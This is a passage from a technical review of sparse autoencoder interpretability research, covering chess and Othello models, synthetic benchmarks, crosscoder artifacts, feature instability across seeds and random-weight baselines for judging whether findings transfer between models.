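$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\; \max_{i,\,t}\; F_1(i, t;\, g)$$

Board reconstruction measures how well the board can be recovered from all the features together. It uses 1,000 games to find every feature that indicates a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 other games, it predicts that piece on that square whenever any of the corresponding features activates, and computes the $F_1$ of the predicted boards.

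A feature for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" is precise for both pieces but misses most positions that contain only one of them, so it helps reconstruction a lot but coverage only a little. The table gives the best scores for piece locations.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
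| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These results support the view that SAEs mostly learn combinations. The Othello features together contain nearly the whole board (0.95), but single squares rarely have a clean feature of their own (0.52). Poor training of the subject model can't be the main reason for the low coverage, because coverage is also low on the original OthelloGPT.

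SAEs with 8,192 dictionary entries did better than those with 4,096 on both metrics, although the two sizes looked equally good on sparsity and on how well the model predicted moves from their reconstructions. Karvonen and colleagues also tried p-annealing, which starts with the L1 penalty and gradually changes it into something closer to a count of active entries. This change alone improved coverage, so at least part of the shortfall came from the SAEs.

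Karvonen and colleagues didn't settle whether the combinations belong to the model or to the SAE. p-annealing doesn't remove the bias towards combinations, because a count of active entries also favours one entry for a pair over two. The higher scores also don't show exactly what was wrong with the first SAE, because the subject model, the dictionary size, the SAE design and the amount of training (300 million activations instead of about 21 million, counting repeats) all differed from those in the forum post. The scoring changed too, and left out empty squares, the only ones for which the first SAE had accurate features.

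### What the random-weight models add

The best SAE feature for whether the player to move still has a queen had a coverage score of 0.96 on the trained chess model and 0.93 on the random-weight model, which has learned nothing. The high score is therefore very weak evidence about what the trained model learned.

For whether the player can give check, a linear probe scored 0.93 on the trained model and 0.19 on the random one, so the trained model has clearly learned something. The best SAE feature scored 0.54 on the trained model and 0.52 on the random one. Even a score of 0.52 may not show that the feature detects the property, because a feature that is active in every position has an $F_1$ of $2q/(1+q)$, where $q$ is the share of positions in which the property holds. If $q$ is 0.35, that $F_1$ is 0.52. A team with only the SAE might have concluded that the trained model doesn't track this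 property.

Results for forks, where one piece attacks two others, are harder to interpret. The probe scored only 0.68 and the best SAE feature 0.38. The model may represent forks nonlinearly, or it may barely represent them. Researchers know the true state of the board, but not which facts about it the model keeps.

A team can also use known answers to choose settings for a new subject model. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the chess model Maia-2, compared SAE settings by how well their best features detected 93 labelled chess concepts. The study kept these labels separate from those in its main analysis, which avoids tuning the SAE on the labels later used to test it.

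The choice of SAE design still affects results on OthelloGPT. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tried to detect illegal moves from how far the activations shift between one move and the next. Raw activations gave an AUROC of about 0.68, and only some of the eight SAE designs tested did better. The best, a Gated SAE, gave about 0.75.

### Artificial activations with 16,384 known directions

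In a board-game model, researchers know the facts but not the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, removed this uncertainty by building activations from a fixed list of directions:

$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in a space of 768 dimensions, $b$ is a constant offset, and $c_i$ is the strength of direction $i$. On a typical sample, $c_i$ is nonzero for only about 34 directions. The data include some complications found in language. A few directions are common and most are rare. Some are active only when a more general direction is active, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and others tend to occur together.

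Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 entries, on 200 million samples. They scored every entry by how well it detected the direction it matched best. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, had an average $F_1$ of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974. The comparison is approximate, because the probes covered the 4,096 most common directions and the SAE entries covered whichever directions they matched best.

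In these data, the SAEs trail the probes even though every concept is a linear direction by construction. People often suggest that SAEs do badly on a language model because its concepts may not be linear directions, but that can't explain the shortfall here. So if an SAE finds no flattery feature in model B although a probe detects flattery, that gap is no evidence that B represents flattery nonlinearly. B may still do so, but the team would need other evidence to show it.

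The benchmark doesn't separate the effects of the SAE design and the training budget so clearly. A dictionary with 4,096 entries can't have one for each of 16,384 directions, so part of the shortfall may come from its size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch deliberately, arguing that SAEs for language models are always too small as well. Size probably isn't the whole problem, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports synthetic tests in which most designs recovered almost no true directions, even with one entry for each.

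Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature quality. The Matryoshka SAEs had the best features but low explained variance. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose active entries one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the highest explained variance but poor features. When the researchers packed the same directions into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the explained variance of the matching pursuit SAEs rose while their features got worse.

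### Whether synthetic data is easier or harder than real activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE design that fails when every concept is linear is unlikely to work on a language model. That argument holds only if the synthetic data are easier in every way that matters. They are easier in some ways, since real models have more complicated correlations and may also represent some concepts along curves or have properties that nobody has thought to include.

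But the synthetic data may be harder in one respect, the overlap between its directions. On average, each direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need about a billion features to have as much overlap. In a model with 6,000 or more dimensions, even ten trillion random directions would overlap less. An SAE could therefore fail on the benchmark because of a degree of overlap that a large language model doesn't have.

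The benchmark reproduces patterns seen in language models, which is the best evidence that it is relevant. In both settings, SAEs trail probes, Matryoshka SAEs have good features despite poor reconstruction, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well. The ranking of the designs also stayed broadly the same when the researchers varied the correlations, the hierarchy and how often directions were active. The benchmark is therefore reasonable for comparing designs, but 0.88 is not an estimate of how well an SAE works on any particular language model, since nobody knows how many directions the benchmark should have or how strongly they should correlate.

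Researchers can also use known directions to test the scores given to SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check whether common scores for SAE quality rise and fall with true quality, which is impossible to check directly on a language model.

### A bad dictionary or a bad encoder

An SAE can fail because its dictionary contains the wrong directions, or because its encoder activates the wrong entries of a good dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes on artificial activations by replacing one part while keeping the other.

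To replace the encoder, they used FISTA, a standard algorithm that needs a dictionary $W$ but no trained encoder. For each activation vector $x$, it searches for the entries $f$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x - Wf\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1$$

An SAE's encoder estimates $f$ in a single step, using what it learned in training, while FISTA solves for $f$ separately for each input, over about a hundred steps. Barin-Pacela and colleagues scored the results by the average correlation between the recovered strengths and the true ones, where 1 is perfect.

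| Dictionary | How the active entries are found | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| From the SAE | SAE encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| From the SAE | FISTA | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by alternating with FISTA | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95 |
| True directions | FISTA | at least 0.95 |

Replacing the encoder while keeping the SAE's dictionary barely helped, but replacing the dictionary while keeping FISTA helped a lot, so the dictionary was the main problem. The high score with the true directions also shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the concepts.

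A poor choice of $\lambda$ could have hurt FISTA's results with the SAE's dictionary, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 2. With 5,000 concepts, the best value raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAE types, which was still far below the result with the true directions.

TopK SAEs are an exception on small problems. With 100 concepts, their dictionary directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA reached a correlation of about 0.87 using that dictionary. In a related experiment with the same number of concepts, the TopK encoder levelled off at roughly 0.35 to 0.45. The problem seems to be the encoder, so the general conclusion about dictionaries may not apply to every SAE design.

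The results on larger problems are harder to interpret because the training sets were small. With 10,000 concepts, even the dictionary learned with FISTA scored only about 0.3, but the 5,000 training samples had 10 active concepts each, so a typical concept appeared about five times. Any method might fail with so few examples. A shortage of data is a less likely explanation with 100 concepts, because increasing the training set to 100,000 samples barely improved the TopK and ReLU SAEs and made the JumpReLU SAE worse.

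Researchers can't run the full comparison on real activations because the true directions are unknown. But Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared methods on eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% with the FISTA-learned dictionary, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with a probe on the raw activations. The ordering fits the synthetic results, but the differences are small and don't show which part of the SAE caused its lower accuracy.

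A team that can't find a flattery feature in model B can still run half of the test by keeping the SAE's dictionary, using FISTA at several values of $\lambda$ to find the active entries, and scoring the features again. If one now detects flattery, the encoder was the problem and the team doesn't need a new dictionary. If none does, the dictionary probably has no suitable entry, and the team still has to find out whether the cause is the SAE's design, its training budget or model B.

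## Patterns created by the sparsity objective or by the shape of the representations

An SAE can reconstruct activations well, have few dead features and still show patterns that come from its training objective. Dorrell derived conditions that any optimal sparse dictionary must satisfy, whatever network the activations come from. If an SAE feature in model B looks odd in a way these conditions require, the oddity is not evidence about B.

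### Why a dictionary can't keep both "dog" and "labrador"

Suppose a model represents "dog" along a direction $a$ and "labrador" along a direction $b$, both of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Every labrador is a dog, so the strength $c$ of "labrador" is positive only on tokens where the strength $p$ of "dog" is positive too. A dictionary with one entry for each concept reconstructs the activation as $pa + cb$, and its L1 penalty is proportional to $p + c$.

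Now tilt the labrador entry slightly towards "dog", from $b$ to $b + \varepsilon a$. The dog entry can then be weaker on labradors, and the reconstruction stays the same:

$$pa + cb = (p - \varepsilon c)\,a + c\,(b + \varepsilon a)$$

Dictionary entries must have length 1, so the strength of the tilted entry is $c$ times the length of $b + \varepsilon a$, or about $c(1 + \varepsilon\cos\theta)$. The total strength therefore falls by about $\varepsilon c\,(1 - \cos\theta)$. This decrease is positive unless the two directions are identical, so the original dictionary was not optimal.

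If the directions are perpendicular and both strengths are 1, the tilting can continue until the dog entry reaches zero on labradors. One combined entry then replaces the two and has a lower total strength, as with the pairs of discs in Othello. The dog feature is active on every dog except labradors. This pattern is called feature absorption. In a real example, a feature for words starting with S is inactive on the word "short", which has its own feature.

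A larger dictionary has room to do the same for other breeds, until many narrow features replace the broad one, which is called feature splitting. In one SAE study, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into separate features for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text when the dictionary grew.

The tilt costs something only if "labrador" is sometimes active without "dog". On those tokens the dog entry would need a negative strength, which the SAE doesn't allow. The SAE can add a constant to the dog entry on every token and let the bias cancel it, but the L1 penalty then rises everywhere. Comparing this cost with the saving gives the condition for the two features to coexist:

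$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\max\,(c \text{ on tokens where "dog" is off})}{\text{mean of } c \text{ over all tokens}}$$

This is Dorrell's condition for a pair of features. If "labrador" is never active without "dog", the right-hand side is zero, so the condition fails for any two different directions.

The argument doesn't depend on how the model uses either concept. A model can have a good general representation of flattery while its SAE has separate features for praising essays and praising opinions, plus a general feature that fails to fire on some flattery. If model B's dictionary is larger than model A's, the best single feature for flattery may score worse on B just because of the difference in dictionary size. A team can check for this by scoring a small group of features together on both models.

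Splitting also doesn't have to stop at natural concepts as the dictionary grows. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary with unlimited entries can give nearly every data point its own entry. The number of features can also depend on how often a variable is active. For activations that vary along a single line, and with a small penalty, the optimal SAE uses one feature if the variable is active less than half the time and two features with opposite directions if it is active more often. The same variable could therefore get one feature in model A and an opposing pair in model B just because B's training text contains it more often.

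### Checking an SAE on new data

Dorrell tested the pair condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. On the kind of web text used to train the SAE, none of the 14 million pairs among its 3,700 most active features violated the condition. There were also no violations on English Wikipedia, but there were some on German Wikipedia, French Wikipedia and computer code. For example, one feature responds to French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia, it is active so widely that a grammatical feature for "as" and "like" is never active without it, although the two are rarely active together in English.

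Dorrell also applied the same SAE to other layers of GPT-2.

| Layer | Variance unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

The number of violations is a weak indicator of how poorly an SAE fits. At layer 7 the unexplained variance had doubled but there were no violations, and at layer 10 the SAE did worse than guessing the mean but had only three. The count can stay low because a pair can pass if the narrower feature is active without the other on a single token. The test is more useful for finding which features have changed their behaviour. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 violations involved one feature. It was active on 6% to 38% of tokens near the start of a text at layer 8, and on all of them at layer 6. A team that reuses an SAE on a fine-tuned model could look for such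 features before interpreting a new overlap as an effect of fine-tuning.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets them may still be wrong. Dorrell also derived them for an ideal L1 dictionary, without the limits of a real encoder.

### Crosscoders that made shared features look new

The sparsity objective can also create a false difference between two models. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once, typically a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Each feature $j$ has one strength $f_j$ for both models but a separate decoder direction for each, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers had interpreted such "chat-only" features as concepts that fine-tuning introduced.

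Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many of these features to the L1 penalty, which for crosscoders is

$$\sum_j f_j\,\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

The sparsity penalty can shrink a weak decoder direction to zero, which is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's, and fix $f_j$ at 1. With a penalty weight of $\mu$, the best decoder length $m$ for a true length $t$ minimises $(t-m)^2 + \mu m$, which gives $m = t - \mu/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\mu = 0.5$, the chat direction gets a length of 0.75 and the base direction gets zero. The concept then appears chat-only in the crosscoder, although the base model represents it at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

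The other problem is latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder represents a shared concept with a chat-only feature and a separate base-only feature that are active on the same tokens, instead of with one shared feature. The sparsity penalty is the same either way, so it does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in the same direction.

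To detect both problems, they measure how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model's activations. They find the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that best fits a target $y$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - y(x_i)\big\|^2$$

After complete shrinkage, the concept is missing from the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model, so it remains in the reconstruction error. After latent decoupling, the concept is in the reconstruction because other features supply it. Minder and colleagues therefore compute $\beta$ for both the base model's error and its reconstruction, and divide each by the corresponding value for the chat model. They accept a feature as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

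On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder with the same average number of active features had fewer chat-only features, and most of them passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise decoder length, so its objective creates no incentive to shrink a weak direction to zero. It also discourages duplicate features, because each duplicate uses up another of the limited number of active entries.

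Minder and colleagues then added chat features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a reply for both crosscoders. They had captured the difference between the models equally well, so the L1 crosscoder's error was in which features it labelled as new. For BatchTopK, adding the half of the candidate features ranked most chat-specific by decoder length closed 50% of the gap, and adding the other half closed 6%. For L1, the important features could be identified using the two ratios but not decoder length.

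While an L1 crosscoder may report differences that don't exist, a BatchTopK crosscoder may miss differences that fine-tuning made. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied models fine-tuned to have a narrow quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word. These changes are rare and small, so they contribute little to the reconstruction error, and the limited active entries go to features that both models share. The paper added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations and reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that can differ. In ten fine-tuned models, this version found features that could steer the quirk, while earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects.

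### What each type of SAE assumes

The encoder also builds in assumptions about how concepts are represented. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out where in activation space a feature of each SAE type can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK feature is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so its region is more flexible and depends mainly on the angle of the activation vector. But TopK allows the same number of active features on every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

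Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. When a flat boundary could separate a cluster from the rest, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had features that detected it perfectly ($F_1$ of 1). For a cluster closer to the origin, which no flat boundary could isolate, their best features had an $F_1$ below about 0.5. In another test, five clusters ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU could activate more features for clusters with more dimensions.

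If model A represents a concept along 6 dimensions and model B along 30, a TopK SAE with $k = 16$ could succeed on A and fail on B, while a ReLU SAE might do equally well on both. Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE that handles both kinds of cluster, but they designed the tests around the same two properties. The tests also cover only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a token of real text usually involves many concepts at once.

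### Concepts spread along curves

Some concepts have a range of values, and models often arrange these along a curve or surface. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours, and found smooth shapes. Moving the activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday gradually changed the model's predictions, so the shape affects behaviour.

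A circle lies in a plane, so in principle a small fixed group of features could describe every point on it. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. Alternatively, each feature can cover one stretch of the curve, which they call tiling. Dilution falls between these, with many overlapping features active at each point and no small group describing the whole shape.

They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama and, for each shape, added features one by one until the reconstruction stopped improving. This took many more features than the shape has dimensions, which indicates dilution. For the years, most SAEs had some features that were active once every ten years, matching the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. A team looking for a single "year" feature would not find one, even though the SAE's features together preserve the information.

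Bhalla and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains several well-known problems with SAEs. In their view, different training runs find different features because one curve can be divided in many ways, steering with a single feature is unreliable because it pushes the activations off the curve, and individual features are hard to interpret because each covers only part of the curve.

This can happen, but SAEs also fail when nothing is curved. The argument about dogs and labradors uses only straight directions, and SAEs detected concepts less well than probes did on artificial activations made entirely of such directions. Features can also differ between runs without curvature. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions, 80 spread over the whole space and 20 in a single plane. TopK SAEs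 recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features for the 20 reappeared with another seed only about a quarter of the time, because many combinations of directions in a plane can produce the same point.

Only part of Bhalla and colleagues' explanation still holds. One small region of activation space can have several equally good descriptions, but curvature is only one possible cause. Even when the shapes are curved, the SAE's settings affect how well its features capture them. In artificial data with 48 known shapes, small groups of features captured the shapes best when about four features could be active, and less well with fewer or more.

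An SAE's failure to find a concept in model B is therefore poor evidence that B represents the concept along a curve. A team could test this for flattery by writing replies that range from mildly to extremely flattering, plotting B's average activation at each level, and checking whether moving B's activations along the resulting path changes its behaviour smoothly. If the averages lie on a straight line, curvature is unlikely to be why the SAE failed.

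### Features that change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed. Like Ghosh and colleagues, they counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a close match. Only 30% of features were shared on Llama 3 8B, and 42% on Pythia-160M. When they trained SAEs with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a feature that is easy to interpret may not recur with another seed.

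The overlap falls as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues found this on a Gemini embedding model, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a very high overlap for a tiny SAE trained on whole sentences.

| Subject model | Dictionary entries | Matched with another seed |
|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B, a reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% |
| Gemini embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
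| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

The studies matched features in different ways, so only the three Gemini rows are directly comparable. Even among those, the largest SAE also had twice as many active entries, and Paulo and Belrose found that having more active entries reduces the overlap too. The gap between Pythia and Llama isn't evidence that larger models have less stable concepts, because the Llama dictionary was four times as large.

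Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way rather than listing the features a model truly uses. Gerasimov and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues suggest instead that SAEs trained with different seeds often describe the same structure in different ways.

The choice of SAE clearly contributes to these patterns. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAE types on the same layer of GPT-2, so the geometry was the same for all of them. They called a feature stable if it reappeared with at least 95% of other seeds and unstable if it reappeared with at most 5%.

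| SAE type | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The first two SAEs reconstruct the activations about equally well, but the TopK SAE has about nine times as many unstable features. Part of that gap may come from the single dominant direction in GPT-2's activations, which TopK reconstructs differently with each seed. Longer training reduced the TopK SAE's share of unstable features, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that tying each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction made dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B more alike across seeds. Since the subject model stayed the same, the instability that tying removed came from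 the SAE.

The evidence for a shared structure is that the unstable features of one SAE occupy much the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual directions differ. But this subspace is large. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the activation space, or some 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, whereas the days of the week lie in a two-dimensional plane. The overlap shows that the differences between seeds aren't completely arbitrary, but it doesn't identify which shared structure the features describe.

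The unstable features also seem to matter less. They responded more often to word fragments and punctuation, and removing them damaged the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable features. These are average differences, so an individual unstable feature could still represent an important concept.

When a feature from model A fails to replicate in model B, it helps to know the probability $r$ that the feature recurs in an SAE trained on A with a new seed. If B were just like A, the team would miss the feature in all of $n$ independent SAEs on B with probability $(1-r)^n$. With $r = 0.3$, that is 70% for one SAE, 17% for five and 3% for ten. With $r = 0.95$, even a single miss would be surprising, with a probability of 5%. The average recurrence rate over all features is a poor substitute for $r$, because in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment most features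 recurred either nearly always or almost never.

Comparing SAEs across seeds only works if the seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, that all its SAEs started from the same seed. Features may match between these SAEs partly because of that shared seed. *Aligned Training* similarly attributes the stability reported for archetypal SAEs, another design, to shared starting values.

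Matching directions also don't show that two features do the same job. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that even with a fixed dictionary, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. For example, suppose a dictionary has entries along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the diagonal between them. The point $(2,1)$ is two units of the first entry plus one of the second, or one unit of the first plus 1.41 of the diagonal. Both reconstructions are exact and use two active entries, so TopK training doesn't favor either. A team that finds a flattery direction in both models' dictionaries should therefore run the same replies through both models and check that the two features are active on the same replies.

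## Random baselines and rival tools on the same model

A finding that seems to transfer can mislead as easily as one that doesn't. If an SAE would score just as well on an untrained network, or a dictionary of random directions would score just as well on model B, then a good score on B is weak evidence about B. Researchers can check for this by replacing part of the experiment with random numbers. When a finding seems not to transfer, they can run a different tool on the same activations to see whether the information is there.

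### SAEs on models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for four altered versions of the models:

- The step-0 version has the weights that the model had before any training.
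- A re-randomised version has random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- Another re-randomised version keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input and output, and randomises everything else.
- The noise control keeps the trained weights but gives each token a fresh random input vector every time it occurs.

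Each SAE was scored by having Llama-3.1-70B describe 100 of its features, then judge from each description whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. On Pythia-6.9B, features from the three random-weight versions scored about as well as features from the trained model, while the noise control scored near chance. The random-weight versions were also much closer to the trained model than to the noise control on reconstruction. Among the smallest models, the trained versions had a clearer lead. Training the SAEs on ten times as many tokens gave similar results for the two models retested, so too little training doesn't explain the results.

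A random network can have features that are easy to describe because its input already has structure. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ contains a few nonzero strengths. A layer that multiplies the input by a random matrix $W$ outputs

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but their strengths are the same and just as sparse, so an SAE can still find the directions. Real layers are nonlinear, however, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random layers only preserve this sparsity or also add to it. In the noise control, a token has no fixed vector, so the layers have no consistent structure to preserve.

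Heap and colleagues could separate the trained model from the random ones by measuring how many different tokens a feature responds to. They took each feature's strongest examples and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero. Many features in the random models were close to this. For example, one feature in the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". Entropy rose with depth in the trained model but stayed low in the random ones. High entropy isn't a good sign by itself, since the noise control had high entropy at every layer. But only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

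Description scores rose with model size in both the random and the trained versions. Heap and colleagues suspect the cause is dictionary size, which they set to 64 times the length of the activation vector. Better descriptions from a larger model therefore don't show that it has clearer concepts.

### Tests with labelled concepts

Tests that use labelled concepts are harder for a random model to pass. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs on the trained and step-0 versions of Pythia-1B using *SAEBench*, a benchmark with eight tests of SAE quality. SAEs on the trained model did much better at predicting labels from a few features and at removing an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier meant to detect professions. Description scores again differed only slightly.

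The random model scored higher on one test, targeted probe perturbation, which removes the features most relevant to one class, such as reviews of musical instruments, and measures how much more accuracy that class's probe loses than the probes for other classes. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores between models, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't obviously explain why the random model scored higher, since a probe that starts lower has less accuracy to lose. The random model may carry information about a class mostly in features for single words, so that removing a few of them removes most of the information.

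Linear probes on the residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the one with random weights. The labels cover topics such as professions, languages and product categories. Individual words often reveal these topics, and random weights preserve much of the information about which words occurred. Only the ten-point difference depends on what the model learned in training, so a team that trains a similar probe on model B and gets 84% has learned almost nothing about B.

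### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise the tool. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. A frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random decoder directions and learns only the encoder. A frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random encoder weights and learns only the thresholds and the decoder. In a soft-frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value.

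The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active entries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns show how accurately the best single feature or the best five predict a label, and chance accuracy is 0.50.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
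| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of features from the soft-frozen SAE were accurate 88% of the time, compared with 90% for the fully trained one. The size of these dictionaries partly explains the probing results. Each has 73,728 entries, and some of that many random directions will correlate with almost any label by chance.

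The paper's conclusion that the frozen SAEs match the trained ones is somewhat too strong. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, higher single-feature probing accuracy in 21, and higher editing scores in 20.

The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction $d$ that has to stay within 0.8 of its random start $r$ can still become

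$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the entry can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a useful direction. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 leaves a learned part of only 0.31. With that limit, explained variance fell to 0.69 and single-feature probing to 0.64, but editing stayed at 0.68. The fully frozen versions are the stronger evidence that random directions can score well, and they lose more.

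Some of the close editing scores may only mean that neither the trained nor the frozen SAE worked. The editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at both, so an edit that has no effect would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the frozen ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

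The soft-frozen design came from observing an ordinary JumpReLU SAE during training. After 5% of training, its explained variance was 0.80, close to the final 0.86, but most decoder directions were still near their random starting values. If they remain there at the end of training, that would help explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different features.

The same paper tested SAEs on artificial activations, with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and a dictionary of the right size. When some directions were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. The directions overlap heavily, as they do in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's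 artificial data, but TopK's near-perfect score shows that they could be recovered. TopK didn't have the same advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions came about as close to the trained SAE as the other designs' frozen versions did.

### When a transfer only looks successful

Both kinds of baseline change what counts as a replication. Suppose feature descriptions score 0.78 on model A and 0.80 on model B, while the same procedure scores 0.60 on a random-weight version of A and 0.79 on a random-weight version of B (all four numbers are invented). The trained models' scores alone suggest a successful transfer, but comparing them with the baselines shows that training gave A more describable features and gives almost no evidence that it did so for B. The team would need a random baseline for each model because the baseline varies with model size.

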